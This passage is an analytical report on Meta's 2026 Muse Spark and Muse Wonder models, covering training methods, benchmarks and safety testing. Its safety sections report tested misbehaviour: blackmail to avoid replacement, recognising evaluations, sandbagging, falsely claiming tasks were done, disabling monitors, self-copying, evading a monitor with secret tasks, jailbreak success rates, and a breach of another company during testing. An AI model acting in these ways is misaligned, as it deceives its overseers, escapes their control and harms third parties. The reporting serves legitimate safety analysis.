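Other developers have found the same pattern. In its June report on the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) describes an RL framework designed for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". Unlike Meta's text, Microsoft's report names its tests: a 2025 mathematics competition and a difficult selection of recent programming problems. Magic also observed continued log-linear gains in a short RL run on mathematics. Meta had therefore acquired a capability that its competitors also had. This was probably the most important part of the rebuild, because Meta had shipped Llama 4 without a reasoning model.

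How much reinforcement learning (RL) can improve a model depends on the supply of tasks. Kan and colleagues call RL "the most important scaling law for improving AI capabilities today". They quote Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who thinks existing algorithms could automate white-collar work if developers had enough of the right data. Performance stops rising once the model has mastered its tasks, so Meta needs a steady supply of harder ones. Most of the engineers it assigned to write them started only after Muse Spark came out.

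Williams doubts that this kind of progress is enough. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI lead because of the less measurable side of post-training, which gives a model its creativity, resourcefulness and ethical grounding. He suspected that Muse Spark's scores overstated its usefulness, and he predicted that Meta's "metrics-obsessed culture" would help it catch up but would be a poor guide once it got near the front. The RL charts count correct answers, so they can't be used to test his claim. When Kan and colleagues tried the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, in July, they noticed a fault of the type he had in mind. The model tended to ignore warnings in code instead of fixing their causes.

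### The price of thinking

Rewarding a reasoning model only for correct answers does not discourage long reasoning. Extra steps sometimes improve the answer and seldom make it worse, so the model learns to check the same result repeatedly and to weigh options that barely differ. Meta wanted to offer Muse Spark to billions of people, and every unnecessary token costs money and slows the response. Meta's RL therefore rewarded correctness "subject to a penalty on thinking time".

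Meta did not publish the formula. A simple version would be

reward = 1 for a correct answer (0 for a wrong one) − 0.01 for every 1,000 tokens

On an easy problem, the model might be right 90% of the time with 20,000 tokens of reasoning and 80% of the time with 5,000. After subtracting length penalties of 0.20 and 0.05, the average rewards are 0.70 and 0.75, so training favours the shorter reasoning. On a hard problem, the success rates might be 60% and 20%. The same penalties leave rewards of 0.40 and 0.15, so training favours the longer reasoning. One penalty can teach the model to think briefly about easy problems and at length about hard ones.

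The penalty is hard to set. At 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, the long attempt at the hard problem earns 0.60 − 1.00 = −0.40 and the short one earns −0.05, so a wild guess with no reasoning would score higher than either. Researchers call this length collapse, and it is one reason some teams train a separate model to judge which steps are redundant, according to *Meta's Muse Spark Learned to Stop Wasting Tokens* (2026).

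On AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, and some other tests, Meta found that Muse Spark at first improved by thinking for longer. The model then abruptly began to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, which Meta calls "thought compression". After that, its solutions grew longer again and its results improved further.

Meta explained little beyond the penalty, but the form of the reward suggests an explanation. The example below uses invented numbers and the same penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens.

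| Point in training | Tokens per problem | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,000 | 50% | 0.46 |
| After learning to think longer | 12,000 | 80% | 0.68 |
| After compression | 5,000 | 80% | 0.75 |
| After extending again | 8,000 | 90% | 0.82 |

Early in training, longer reasoning produces so many more correct answers that the added reward easily outweighs the penalty for using more tokens. Once the model solves most of the problems, it has fewer correct answers left to gain, and cutting wasted tokens becomes the easiest way to raise the reward. Each remaining token is then more useful, so adding some back for the problems that are still too hard can raise the reward again. This explains the order of events, but not why the change was so sudden.

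*Meta's Muse Spark Learned to Stop Wasting Tokens* gives a different account, in which Meta gradually increased the penalty during training until the model switched strategies. Meta's post mentions no such increase. Compression would be more surprising under a constant penalty, because a model that compresses its reasoning when the penalty rises is just responding to the increase.

Other teams had already found that much of what reasoning models write is unnecessary. The same article describes how Nvidia used a simple length penalty to shorten a model's responses by more than 70% with almost no loss of accuracy. A fast mode in another method, Draft-Thinking, used 76.7% fewer tokens and lost less than 2% in accuracy.

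Training with a penalty compresses reasoning by changing the model, so that it needs less reasoning for the same answer. The effort settings that many companies offer leave the model unchanged, and a user who lowers the effort gets less reasoning and usually worse answers.

Some independent evidence suggests that Meta succeeded. Muse Spark used about 59 million tokens on Artificial Analysis's set of tests, according to *Life After Llama*, while GPT-5.4 used 116 million and Claude Opus 4.6 about 158 million. GPT-5.4 scored clearly higher than Muse Spark, so some of its extra tokens probably improved its score. Claude, though, finished only one point ahead of Muse Spark with more than two and a half times as many tokens. These counts combine thinking and answer tokens, and the comparison excludes price per token, which Meta had not yet set.

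### Sixteen agents and one clock

The penalty makes reasoning cheaper. Running several copies of the model in parallel makes it more plentiful without making users wait much longer.

In Muse Spark's Contemplating mode, several agents work in parallel to propose solutions, refine them and combine the results. Meta reported that this performed better than one agent thinking for longer, at "comparable latency". If a model writes 100 tokens per second, one copy takes 320 seconds to produce 32,000 tokens of reasoning. Sixteen copies working in parallel can produce the same total in 20 seconds by writing 2,000 tokens each, plus the time to combine their work.

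A comparison at equal delay favors the group, because sixteen agents working for 20 seconds use about sixteen times as much computation as one agent working for the same time. Meta's result therefore shows that it can get better answers by using more chips, which is useful for a company with so many, but not that parallel reasoning is more efficient. The two methods do complement each other. If compression halves the number of tokens each agent needs, Meta can run twice as many agents for the same money.

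Pass@16 roughly indicates the best that parallel agents could achieve. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time will find the right answer at least once in 97% of groups of sixteen attempts. But the system still has to pick out that answer, and only about three agents in sixteen will be right. A simple vote selects the correct answer if the other thirteen all give different answers, but a wrong one if five of them make the same mistake.

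Voting works best where answers are short and easy to compare, as in mathematics. Essays or travel plans may all differ, leaving no identical answers to count. Developers then need a verifier, a model that judges the candidates. *Meta's Muse Spark Learned to Stop Wasting Tokens* argues that verifiers are becoming the bottleneck because copies of a model can produce candidates so easily. It cites research by Snell and colleagues in which a small model with a verifier, given many parallel attempts, outperformed a model 14 times its size. Meta wrote that its agents "collaborate" but did not explain how they settle on an answer.

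The size of the benefit from parallel agents is also unclear. Meta reported a score of 58% with parallel agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, while Artificial Analysis measured 39.9% in the ordinary Thinking mode. The two organisations may have tested under different conditions, so the agents may not account for the whole gap.

### The design of the later open models

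Meta has not published Muse Spark's architecture, but it released two related models with open weights in August and October 2026. These are evidence only of their own designs, because Meta could have changed a great deal in the four to six months after Muse Spark, and a small model can differ in design from the large one it learned from.

The smaller model is Muse Glimmer, which Meta distilled from its larger Muse models and released on 10 August. It has 30 billion parameters, including 2 billion in a component that processes images and video, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). It is a dense model, not a mixture of experts.

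Glimmer's 52 attention layers are arranged in 13 groups of four. In three layers of each group, each token can draw only on a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. In the fourth, it can draw on all the text before it. This design avoids the sudden breaks of chunked attention, which reportedly contributed to Behemoth's problems.

In a text of 32,000 tokens, the sliding window cuts the number of token pairs in a layer from about 512 million to 63 million. The average over a group of four layers is still only 176 million, or roughly a third of the full amount. Glimmer also keeps a sixteenth as much data about earlier tokens in memory, because groups of 16 attention heads (units that each detect a different kind of connection between tokens) share one set of stored data.

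The larger model, Muse Spark Open, followed on 15 October. Meta says it has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for any one token. That is about 5%, close to Maverick's 4%, so Meta kept Llama 4's approach of activating only a small share of the parameters for each token. Muse Spark Open has about twice as many parameters as Maverick in total and two and a half times as many active ones.

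These figures may not apply to the April model, whose own specifications are missing. Meta calls Muse Spark Open the "open-weight version of Muse Spark", but it had already released versions 1.1 and 1.2 by then, and the context window had grown from 262,000 tokens in April to a million in October. If the original was nevertheless a similar size, training it took about two and a half times as much computation per token as training Maverick, and Meta used its more efficient recipe to build a stronger model instead of one that took less computation to train.

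## Muse Spark at launch: what the rebuild had produced

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai, and planned to add it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its Ray-Ban glasses over the following weeks. The model was free. It accepted text, images and speech, and answered in text. It had an Instant mode for quick replies and a slower Thinking mode. Meta planned to roll out a Contemplating mode, in which several agents work in parallel, gradually after launch.

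Llama 4 had left people wary of Meta's benchmark scores. In his launch-day article, Kahn reminded readers of the specially tuned Maverick and wrote that Muse Spark seemed to put Meta back in the AI race if independent tests confirmed the results. Artificial Analysis published one such test the same day, because Meta had given it early access to the model.

### Fourth place, with few tokens

Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the model 52 points on the company's index, which by then combined ten benchmarks. Only three models scored higher. The token counts below cover everything each model generated to complete the index, including its reasoning. The rivals' scores come from *Life After Llama*.

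| Model | Index score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 57 million |
| GPT-5.4 | 57 | 120 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 | 157 million |
| Muse Spark | 52 | 58 million |

Llama 4 Maverick scored 18 on this scale and Scout scored 13. Maverick's score of 49 in April 2025 came from an older version of the index with different tests, so it can't be compared with Muse Spark's 52. Part of the rise from 18 to 52 comes from reasoning, which Llama 4 lacked.

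Muse Spark used fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 and Claude, apparently because of Meta's penalty on thinking time. Google had already reached the same efficiency with Gemini, which used almost exactly as many tokens as Muse Spark and scored five points higher. GPT-5.4 and Claude were also running at their highest reasoning settings, and customers could save tokens by choosing lower ones.

In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Muse Spark 1.1 used 94 million tokens on a newer version of the index, about 60% more than Muse Spark had used on the earlier version. GPT-5.4's count fell slightly between the two versions, to 109 million. Some of Muse Spark 1.1's improvement evidently came from longer answers.

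For its headline results, Meta reported that Muse Spark in Contemplating mode scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam and 38% on FrontierScience Research, a test of research-level science problems. The 58% depended on tools as well as parallel agents. A developer guide by Lushbinary lists the score without tools as 50.2%, compared with 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Deep Think and 43.9% for GPT-5.4 Pro. On FrontierScience Research, the guide lists Muse Spark less than two points ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro and 15 points ahead of Deep Think.

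Meta's 58% is 18 points higher than the 39.9% Artificial Analysis measured in Thinking mode. If Artificial Analysis also tested without tools, then tools account for about eight of those points, and other differences, chiefly the extra agents, account for about ten. Meta's comparison with Deep Think and GPT-5.4 Pro was fair, since those are also slow, expensive modes. But most of Meta's users did not yet have the product being compared, and Meta later published a separate safety report for it.

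### Good at images and health, poor at long tasks

The next table compares Muse Spark on each test with the best-scoring rival that Meta, Artificial Analysis or DeepLearning.AI listed. The figures are percentages except in the last two rows, which use Artificial Analysis' own scales.

| Test | Muse Spark | Best rival | Measured or reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts and figures) | 86.4 | GPT-5.4, 82.8 | Meta |
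| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 42.8 | GPT-5.4, 40.1 | Meta |
| DeepSearchQA (research on the web) | 74.8 | Claude Opus 4.6, 73.7 | Meta |
| MMMU-Pro (visual problems in many subjects) | 80.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 82.4 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 89.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94.3 | Meta |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Thinking mode | 39.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 44.7 | Artificial Analysis |
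| Coding Index | 47 | GPT-5.4, 57 | Artificial Analysis |
| GDPval-AA (office and professional work) | 1427 | GPT-5.4, 1676 | Artificial Analysis |

Muse Spark comes first in three rows, all of them Meta's own results, though that alone does not make them unfair. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, Meta ran every model at its highest reasoning effort and generally gave each rival the better of its maker's published score and the score Meta obtained. Meta did choose which benchmarks to publish, but a narrow lead in health is believable because the company had put unusual effort into its health data.

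Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* contains some of the best evidence of the weaknesses Meta admitted in coding and long agent tasks, because the company wanted to know whether the model could speed up AI research by itself. Muse Spark solved 42.9% of programming problems that take a person more than an hour, below the level of about 50% at which Meta considers a model to have the basic engineering skill for autonomous AI research.

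A second test used 30 past machine-learning competitions in which people had competed for medals. Each model had up to 24 hours per competition to build and train a solution. Muse Spark stopped after four hours on average and earned a medal in 15.8% of its attempts, compared with 18.6% for GPT-5.4, 40.7% for Gemini and 52.0% for Claude. Meta's testers found signs that Gemini and Claude had memorized winning solutions to some competitions, so their lead is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Muse Spark's early stopping is still a problem because it left most of the available time unused.

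### Back in the race, or behind the open models?

Artificial Analysis concluded that Meta was "back in the AI race" and had essentially closed the gap to the leading models in one release. Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis were much less impressed in July, writing that one could call Muse Spark "a relative regression" when judged against open models of its time. Llama 3 had been the best open-weight model when it came out, while Muse Spark, a closed model, did worse on most benchmarks than DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two open Chinese models from around the same time.

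Timing explains part of the disagreement, because how competitive a model is can change within a few weeks. On 8 April, Artificial Analysis ranked only three models above Muse Spark, none of them Chinese, and ranked the open Chinese models GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7 below it. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 therefore either were not yet on the index or scored lower on its mix of tests.

The choice of benchmarks matters just as much. Compared with GPT-5.4, Muse Spark was 3.6 points ahead on charts, 2.7 ahead on health and 10 behind on coding. A company that cares equally about charts and health would see an average lead of about three points. Adding coding with the same weight turns that into a deficit of 1.2:

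(3.6 + 2.7 − 10) / 3 ≈ −1.2

Meta's assistant answers health questions and interprets photographs for a very large number of people, so the first calculation is closer to the company's needs. Software developers, who care most about coding, had less reason to switch. In agents' work, Muse Spark beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by more than 100 points on GDPval-AA, although Gemini was well ahead on the index as a whole.

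Kan and colleagues wrote that what mattered was "the slope, not the intercept", meaning Meta's rate of improvement rather than the model's level in April. Replacing almost an entire team was bound to cause a temporary setback, and they thought Meta had now got through it. Rate of improvement is a reasonable way to judge a new lab, but in April the evidence for that rate was two models built a year apart by largely different teams. Some of the improvement also came from catching up, and Meta could not repeat those gains. With Muse Spark, the new team had shown that it could build a strong model, but not how quickly it would build better ones.

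All these scores are from April 2026, and newer models have since overtaken them. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) listed the April model at 43 points, 18 behind the leader, Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis now marks the April model as deprecated and estimates its score at 31. The score fell because Artificial Analysis made its index harder, as it did after Llama 4.

### What Meta tested for safety

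Meta published new safety rules on the day of the launch. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduces the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which replaced an earlier policy and applies to both open and closed models. The framework addresses three kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Loss of control is a new category for AI that acts against its developers' wishes in ways they cannot easily stop.

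For each kind, Meta describes specific threats and tests whether the model could substantially contribute to them. If so, it rates the model "high risk" and has to add safeguards. It may release the model only if the remaining risk is "moderate or lower". The full safety report on Muse Spark is dated 28 April, almost three weeks after the public began using the model. Meta had also given early versions to a small share of its users before the launch, after preliminary tests and with the chemical and biological safeguards on.

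Before Meta added safeguards, Muse Spark probably reached "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons. It did substantially better than human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and Meta could not rule out that it would help an attacker. Meta trained it to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to detect persistent misuse. With these safeguards, Meta AI refused 98.0% of one set of hazardous biology requests, compared with 95.4% for Claude, 75.4% for GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Gemini. The comparison favours Meta because it tested its own finished product with all its protections, but tested its rivals' models through APIs that lack some of the protections in their finished products.

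Meta rated Muse Spark's cyber risk "moderate or lower", largely because the model was not very good at hacking. It solved 65.4% of the challenges in a standard set, compared with about 93% for Claude. It was also easier to manipulate than the best rival models in some respects. When another AI repeatedly tried to talk it into harmful answers, adapting its approach each time, the attacks succeeded in 44.6% of cases, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4, 31.7% for Claude and 81.7% for Gemini. Meta pointed out that such automated attacks are much harder to carry out through a chat window than through an API, which it did not yet offer to the public.

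The most worrying behaviour appeared in tests of loss of control. In one, the model acted as an email agent at an invented company that was about to replace it or change its goals. It could prevent this only by doing something harmful, such as blackmailing an executive. Muse Spark did so in 47.7% of the scenarios and Gemini in about 51%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude never did. Meta still rated the risk "moderate or lower", because the Meta AI assistant could not act independently in this way and because the model was bad at hiding what it did. When Meta told it to complete a secret task alongside its main one while an automated monitor watched, it managed both in 8.8% of attempts. The rate fell below 2% when the monitor could also read its reasoning.

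### A model that recognised its tests

Meta also had Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examine a version from shortly before the launch. *Scheming research*, Apollo's list of its assessments, gives one main finding for Muse Spark: the model had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed. It often described a scenario as an "alignment trap", sometimes named Apollo in its reasoning, and concluded that it should behave honestly because someone was testing it. Neither Apollo's summary nor Meta's account gives the rate.

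A simple calculation shows why this is a problem. The misbehaviour that testers measure is an average over the tests the model recognises and those it takes for real:

measured rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

Here *a* is the share of tests that the model recognises. Suppose a model deceives people in 20% of the cases it treats as real and 2% of those it treats as likely tests. If it recognises 10% of the tests, the measured rate is 18.2%, close to the 20% that real users meet. If it recognises 80%, the measured rate falls to 5.6%, but the rate for real users is still 20%. A new model can therefore seem more honest than the last one just because it recognises more tests.

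Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that showed this effect in OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed passages about being tested from the model's reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in other runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Since they changed only the reasoning, the difference must come from the model's belief that it was being tested.

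Apollo's other results for Muse Spark are hard to interpret for the same reason. The model acted covertly in 8% of cases on average, rising to 30% on impossible coding tasks, which it falsely claimed to have finished. It sandbagged, or deliberately did badly, in 32% of cases when the test instructions explained how the results would affect its release. When given a strong goal and an easy opportunity, it often disabled monitoring or copied itself to another server. Apollo warned that the awareness rate "poses significant challenges to accurately and reliably interpret propensity results". The true rates could be higher, because the model often said it had behaved honestly because it recognised a test.

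The "highest observed" comparison needs some care because Apollo counts awareness that a model writes down, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases for its Mythos Preview model, compared with written awareness in 0.8%. When Meta directly asked models whether a task was a safety test, Muse Spark correctly identified 43% of the tests, about the same as GPT-5.4, while Gemini identified 90%. Muse Spark may have been unusually likely to write that it was being tested without being unusually good at recognising tests. The ranking also lacks one of the main rivals, Claude Opus 4.6, because Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment of it two months earlier.

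### Why Meta released it anyway

After Apollo's finding, Meta used another AI to search Muse Spark's reasoning for signs of suspicion in its own alignment tests. On public benchmarks, the model suspected a test in 17.6% of cases on average. On internal tests that Meta had never discussed publicly, the rate was about 1%. The model may have read about the public benchmarks during training, or Meta's internal scenarios may simply have been more realistic. (The summary of the same report gives slightly different rates, 19.8% and 2.0%.)

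Meta then compared the model's behaviour when it voiced suspicion with its behaviour when it did not. Three benchmarks showed statistically significant differences, all towards better behaviour when it was suspicious:

| Benchmark | Measure | Suspicious | Not suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench | correctly declined to answer | 82% | 57% |
| CharXiv, missing images | described an image it never received | 14% | 32% |
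| IHEval | followed the right instructions when they conflicted | 87% | 82% |

Meta's summary described this as an effect in three of 20 evaluations, but the total is ten in the detailed section and nine in the accompanying table. Several of the nine had too few suspicious cases to be informative. On Meta's sycophancy test, for example, the model voiced suspicion in only three of 1,319 attempts. Only five of the nine had at least 100 suspicious cases, and three of those five showed a difference. Meta's description of this as "limited evidence" of an effect is therefore a generous reading of the results.

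Meta acknowledged that the comparison does not prove that suspicion caused the better behaviour. A question with obviously missing information may both look more like a test and be easier to handle correctly. Editing the reasoning, as in the o3 experiment, would help separate the two explanations. Meta had the access to do this with its own model but reported only the simpler comparison.

Meta decided that evaluation awareness was "not a blocking concern for release". It argued that the affected benchmarks were unrelated to dangerous capabilities or the launch decision. In Meta's chemical and biological tests, the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in at most 2.1% of cases. The model could still be pressured to hide its knowledge. When Meta told it that a model with too much expertise would be shut down, its scores fell by a few points on average, with significant drops on two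 of six tests.

Meta's argument is strong for chemical and biological weapons, because the company had already rated the model "high risk" and added safeguards, so better test results would hardly have changed the decision. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks and loss of control, because those ratings depended on the model doing badly, and Meta had looked for sandbagging only in chemistry and biology. Artificial Analysis' results give some reassurance, since Muse Spark was also mediocre at ordinary agent tasks, where it had no obvious reason to hide its ability.

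The decision was also easier because in April the model was a chat assistant with few powers to act and no public API, so a hidden tendency to deceive its overseers could do limited damage. Wang, as chief AI officer, and Meta's director of alignment and risk were the main decision-makers on the risk ratings, and they consulted the legal, policy and compliance teams. Wang was judging the safety of a model his own lab had built, and Meta's description of the process mentions no outside body that could have stopped the release.

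## The plan to validate each generation before building a larger one

Meta's technical post of 8 April 2026 called Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder". The launch announcement of the same day promised a "deliberate and scientific approach" in which "each generation validates and builds on the last before we go bigger". Meta had made the model "small and fast by design", so fourth place on Artificial Analysis' index was a reasonable start. The plan's first real test was Muse Wonder in October, the only further step Meta had taken by December 2026.

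### Why build in steps

On a scaling ladder, a developer uses small training runs to predict how a larger model will perform. It then trains that model and compares the result with the forecast. If the two agree, the recipe probably works at that size, and the developer can commit more compute to the next model. If the result falls well short, the developer looks for the fault before paying for a bigger run. A result far above the forecast also needs explaining, because it makes the forecast for the next model less reliable.

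The small models add to the cost. Suppose that three models of rising size take 1, 10 and 100 units of compute. A team that goes straight to the largest spends 100 units, while a team that builds all three spends 111. Now suppose there is a probability p that the recipe has a serious flaw, that the flaw already shows in the two smaller models, and that the team can fix it at the first attempt. The first team would have to repeat the large run, but the second would repeat only the small ones. Their average costs are:

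straight to the largest model: 100 + 100p

ladder: 111 + 11p

Training smaller models first is cheaper if p, the risk that the large run fails, is above 11/89, or about 12%. Behemoth's risk was probably higher than that, because it combined several methods that were new to Meta. The smaller models can also be useful products. Muse Spark ran Meta's assistant while the company worked on its successor.

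But some faults appear only at full size, such as breakdowns and delays among tens of thousands of chips. Building a series of progressively larger models also takes longer, unless the developer starts each model before it has finished studying the previous one.

Meta had previewed Llama 4 Behemoth and published some of its scores while the model was still in training, so much of Llama's reputation came to depend on one very large model that Meta never released. It took a very different approach with Muse, releasing the small model first. In April it said larger ones were in development but gave no names, sizes or release dates.

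### Who decides that a model has passed?

In April, Meta wrote that Muse Spark's results "demonstrate that our stack is scaling effectively", but it gave no forecast of the model's scores to compare them with. The Llama 3 team had published both a forecast and the result in 2024. Meta's two April posts also don't specify what level of performance or danger would lead it to decide against building the next model, or who would make that decision. Wang, who runs the lab, and Zhao, who leads its research, presumably advise on it, while Zuckerberg controls the budget.

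Meta was also developing larger models when it released the first one. That work may have been only design and small test runs, which would fit the plan. But if the next large training run had already begun, Meta had started training a larger model before anyone outside the company could see how the first one performed.

Zuckerberg had committed most of the money even earlier. He described the decision on the podcast Cheeky Pint on the day Muse Wonder came out. At the end of 2025, he said, Meta was excited about its progress but had not yet seen the models, and it was about to commit perhaps $100 billion or $200 billion. He recalled asking Wang, "Alex, are you sure this is going to work?"

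Meta could hardly have waited for each model to succeed before ordering more chips. Data centres take years to build, so it would always have been short of chips. Validating each generation before building a larger one therefore protects Meta mainly from wasting a training run, which occupies some of its chips for a few months. It does much less to protect the investment in the chips themselves.

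The spending also puts pressure on whoever judges the results. According to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), Meta's chief financial officer warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Executives would then find it hard to call a mediocre model a failure and leave the new computing power without the larger model it was meant for. Publishing a pass mark in advance would make it harder to lower the standard afterwards.

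### Capable enough and safe enough

As models become more capable, they pass capability tests more easily, but it becomes harder to show that they are safe. For example, if a new model solves far more hacking challenges than its developers expected, that is a good sign for the training recipe but also a reason to delay the release.

Meta has separate rules for safety. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which applied to Muse Spark, covers capabilities that "could lead to severe, large-scale outcomes". By October, Meta was using the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta said that Muse Spark Open, the open-weight model it released that month, had been evaluated for "the most severe risks" and met "the thresholds our framework requires for release".

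A release threshold controls what reaches the public. It does not determine whether Meta should train a larger model, and it cannot prevent harm during testing. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) mentions that a contractor gave a Meta model internet access during testing and the model breached another company. Security during development matters more as the models grow, since a larger model with the same access could do more damage.

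Relying on tests at each step also creates a problem that the plan has no simple way to fix. Apollo Research had found that Muse Spark recognised its evaluations unusually often, and a larger model that recognises even more of them could seem more honest without being so.

### Updates to Muse Spark

Most of the models that Meta released after April were not steps up the ladder.

| Date in 2026 | Model | What it was |
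|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | update for tool use, computer use and coding |
| by August | Muse Spark 1.2 | update |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | small open-weight model distilled from larger ones |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | update for coding and long tasks |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | new generation built on larger base models |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | open-weight version of Muse Spark |

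Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* called the July model "a significant upgrade", especially for agents, one of Muse Spark's weaknesses. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the new model passed 88.1% of the tasks on MCP Atlas, a test of using software tools in several steps, compared with 83.3% for Claude Fable 5. It came second on JobBench, which tests professional tasks from many office jobs, with 54.7%, three points behind Fable 5. The JobBench result is more independent, because Meta owns 49% of Scale AI, which runs the MCP Atlas leaderboard.

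Coding remained a problem for Muse Spark 1.1, which Fortune (2026) reported had trailed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on one open-source coding benchmark. Zuckerberg emphasised price instead, saying Meta was focused on strong models "at very low cost".

For version 1.3, Meta worked on behaviour that matters in long tasks. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), the model asks questions when instructions are ambiguous, confirms before taking consequential actions, and better recognises when it cannot do something. Wang told Axios the model was "very competitive with frontier models".

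He also said that a "meaningful double digit" percentage of programmers had chosen a much cheaper version of Meta's coding product in return for letting the company use their work to improve its models. This gave Meta a new source of realistic tasks while it had suspended recording of its employees' computers.

These updates probably came mostly from better post-training, although Meta has not said whether all the Spark versions share one base model. If they do, Meta could use several months of post-training improvements to learn how much was possible at that size, and later tell more easily how much a larger base added. Muse Glimmer was trained using larger models, so its quality doesn't show what happens when Meta builds a bigger one.

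Version 1.3 also shows that a model can become more capable without getting larger. Meta released it on 2 September with the existing reasoning settings but held back a new "max reasoning" setting until it had finished more safety tests. The weights were presumably the same, so Meta was treating longer reasoning as grounds for further testing.

Wang told Axios that safety was "one of the most important topics internally right now" because Meta was developing more powerful models. He said Meta had "not yet had to pause" and had increased its spending on safety to avoid hitting its "guardrails".

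### Muse Wonder, the larger generation

Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on 12 October, six months after Muse Spark, and called them "the next step on our scaling ladder". Wonder was available the same day to developers and to users of Muse Code, Meta's coding product. Wonder Full was available only to Muse Code subscribers. Meta described their base models as "larger, stronger" than Muse Spark's but did not give a size.

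Meta trained the models at its Prometheus data centre, which it called "gigawatt-scale". By Epoch AI's estimates, Prometheus was still well short of a gigawatt at the time.

The announcement focuses on the weaknesses Meta had admitted in April. "Active Memory" means carrying information between conversations and recalling it when relevant. "Active Focus" means persisting with a difficult goal, trying other approaches after a setback and checking with the user before important steps. Muse Spark had tended to give up early on long tasks. For Wonder, Meta trained on "diverse, long-running tasks" and tested the results with SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long software projects.

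### Performance on unfamiliar tasks

Two models can have similar benchmark scores even though one is much better at unfamiliar tasks. Developers complain of "benchmaxxing" when a model does well only on popular tests, and they praise the "big model smell" of a model with broader ability. Meta tried to measure this difference in breadth by comparing Muse Spark 1.3 with Wonder Full.

Its plot has one point for each reasoning setting of each model. The horizontal position is the model's combined score on the kinds of tasks that Meta concentrated on in post-training. The vertical position is its average score on tasks that Meta did not target. Meta describes the pattern in words, and these invented numbers reproduce it:

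| Model and setting | Targeted tasks | Untargeted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, short reasoning | 60 | 40 |
| Smaller model, long reasoning | 70 | 46 |
| Larger model, short reasoning | 65 | 49 |
| Larger model, long reasoning | 75 | 55 |

With more reasoning, each model gains 10 points on the targeted tasks and 6 on the others, so the two lines on the plot have the same slope, but the larger model's line is higher. When the larger model scores 75 on the targeted tasks, it scores 55 on the others, six points more than the 49 it would score if it followed the smaller model's trend.

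Meta found this kind of upward shift for Wonder Full and attributed it to the stronger base model, which makes what a model learns in post-training "carry over more effectively to unfamiliar tasks". That would be a good reason to keep building larger models, because a personal agent deals with too many combinations of tools and goals for its developers to train it on all of them.

Meta's explanation is plausible, but comparing these two models can't establish it because the comparison doesn't isolate the size of the base. Wonder Full came out almost six weeks after Muse Spark 1.3, and Meta may also have changed its post-training. More varied training tasks would also help a model with unfamiliar ones. The choice of targeted tasks could matter too, because if they matched Spark's training more closely than Wonder's, Spark would do better on the horizontal scale and Wonder would look more versatile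 by comparison. A cleaner experiment would give two base models of different sizes exactly the same post-training.

The result also complicates a plan based on prediction, because Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar tasks than Muse Spark 1.3's trend predicted. This was good for Meta's products, but dangerous abilities are likely to be among the untargeted ones too, since developers don't deliberately train a model to deceive them or break into other companies' computers. If a larger base improves those abilities by more than the smaller model's results suggest, Meta can't rely on the previous generation's safety tests and has to test each new model from the beginning.

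### How good is Wonder?

Forlini (2026) reports in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* that Zuckerberg told the Financial Times that Meta had reached the "frontier". Meta's own benchmarks put the Muse models ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in some areas, including coding and memory.

The independent results are favourable but less sweeping. Artificial Analysis found "a material jump in intelligence over previous Meta models", which does not show how Wonder compares with its rivals. Vals, another testing company, ranked Wonder first on its cybersecurity tests and near the top on several other benchmarks. These results support the claim that Meta had joined the leading group in October, but not that it led overall. OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models by December, so the October comparisons probably overstate Wonder's current position.

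The plan has so far worked well for building models. In six months Meta went from a small model with obvious weaknesses to a larger one that independent testers praised, and it avoided another public embarrassment like Behemoth. Outsiders can't tell how closely Wonder matched Meta's forecasts, because Meta hasn't published them. Good engineers with a lot of computing power might also have succeeded without strictly validating each generation before building a larger one.

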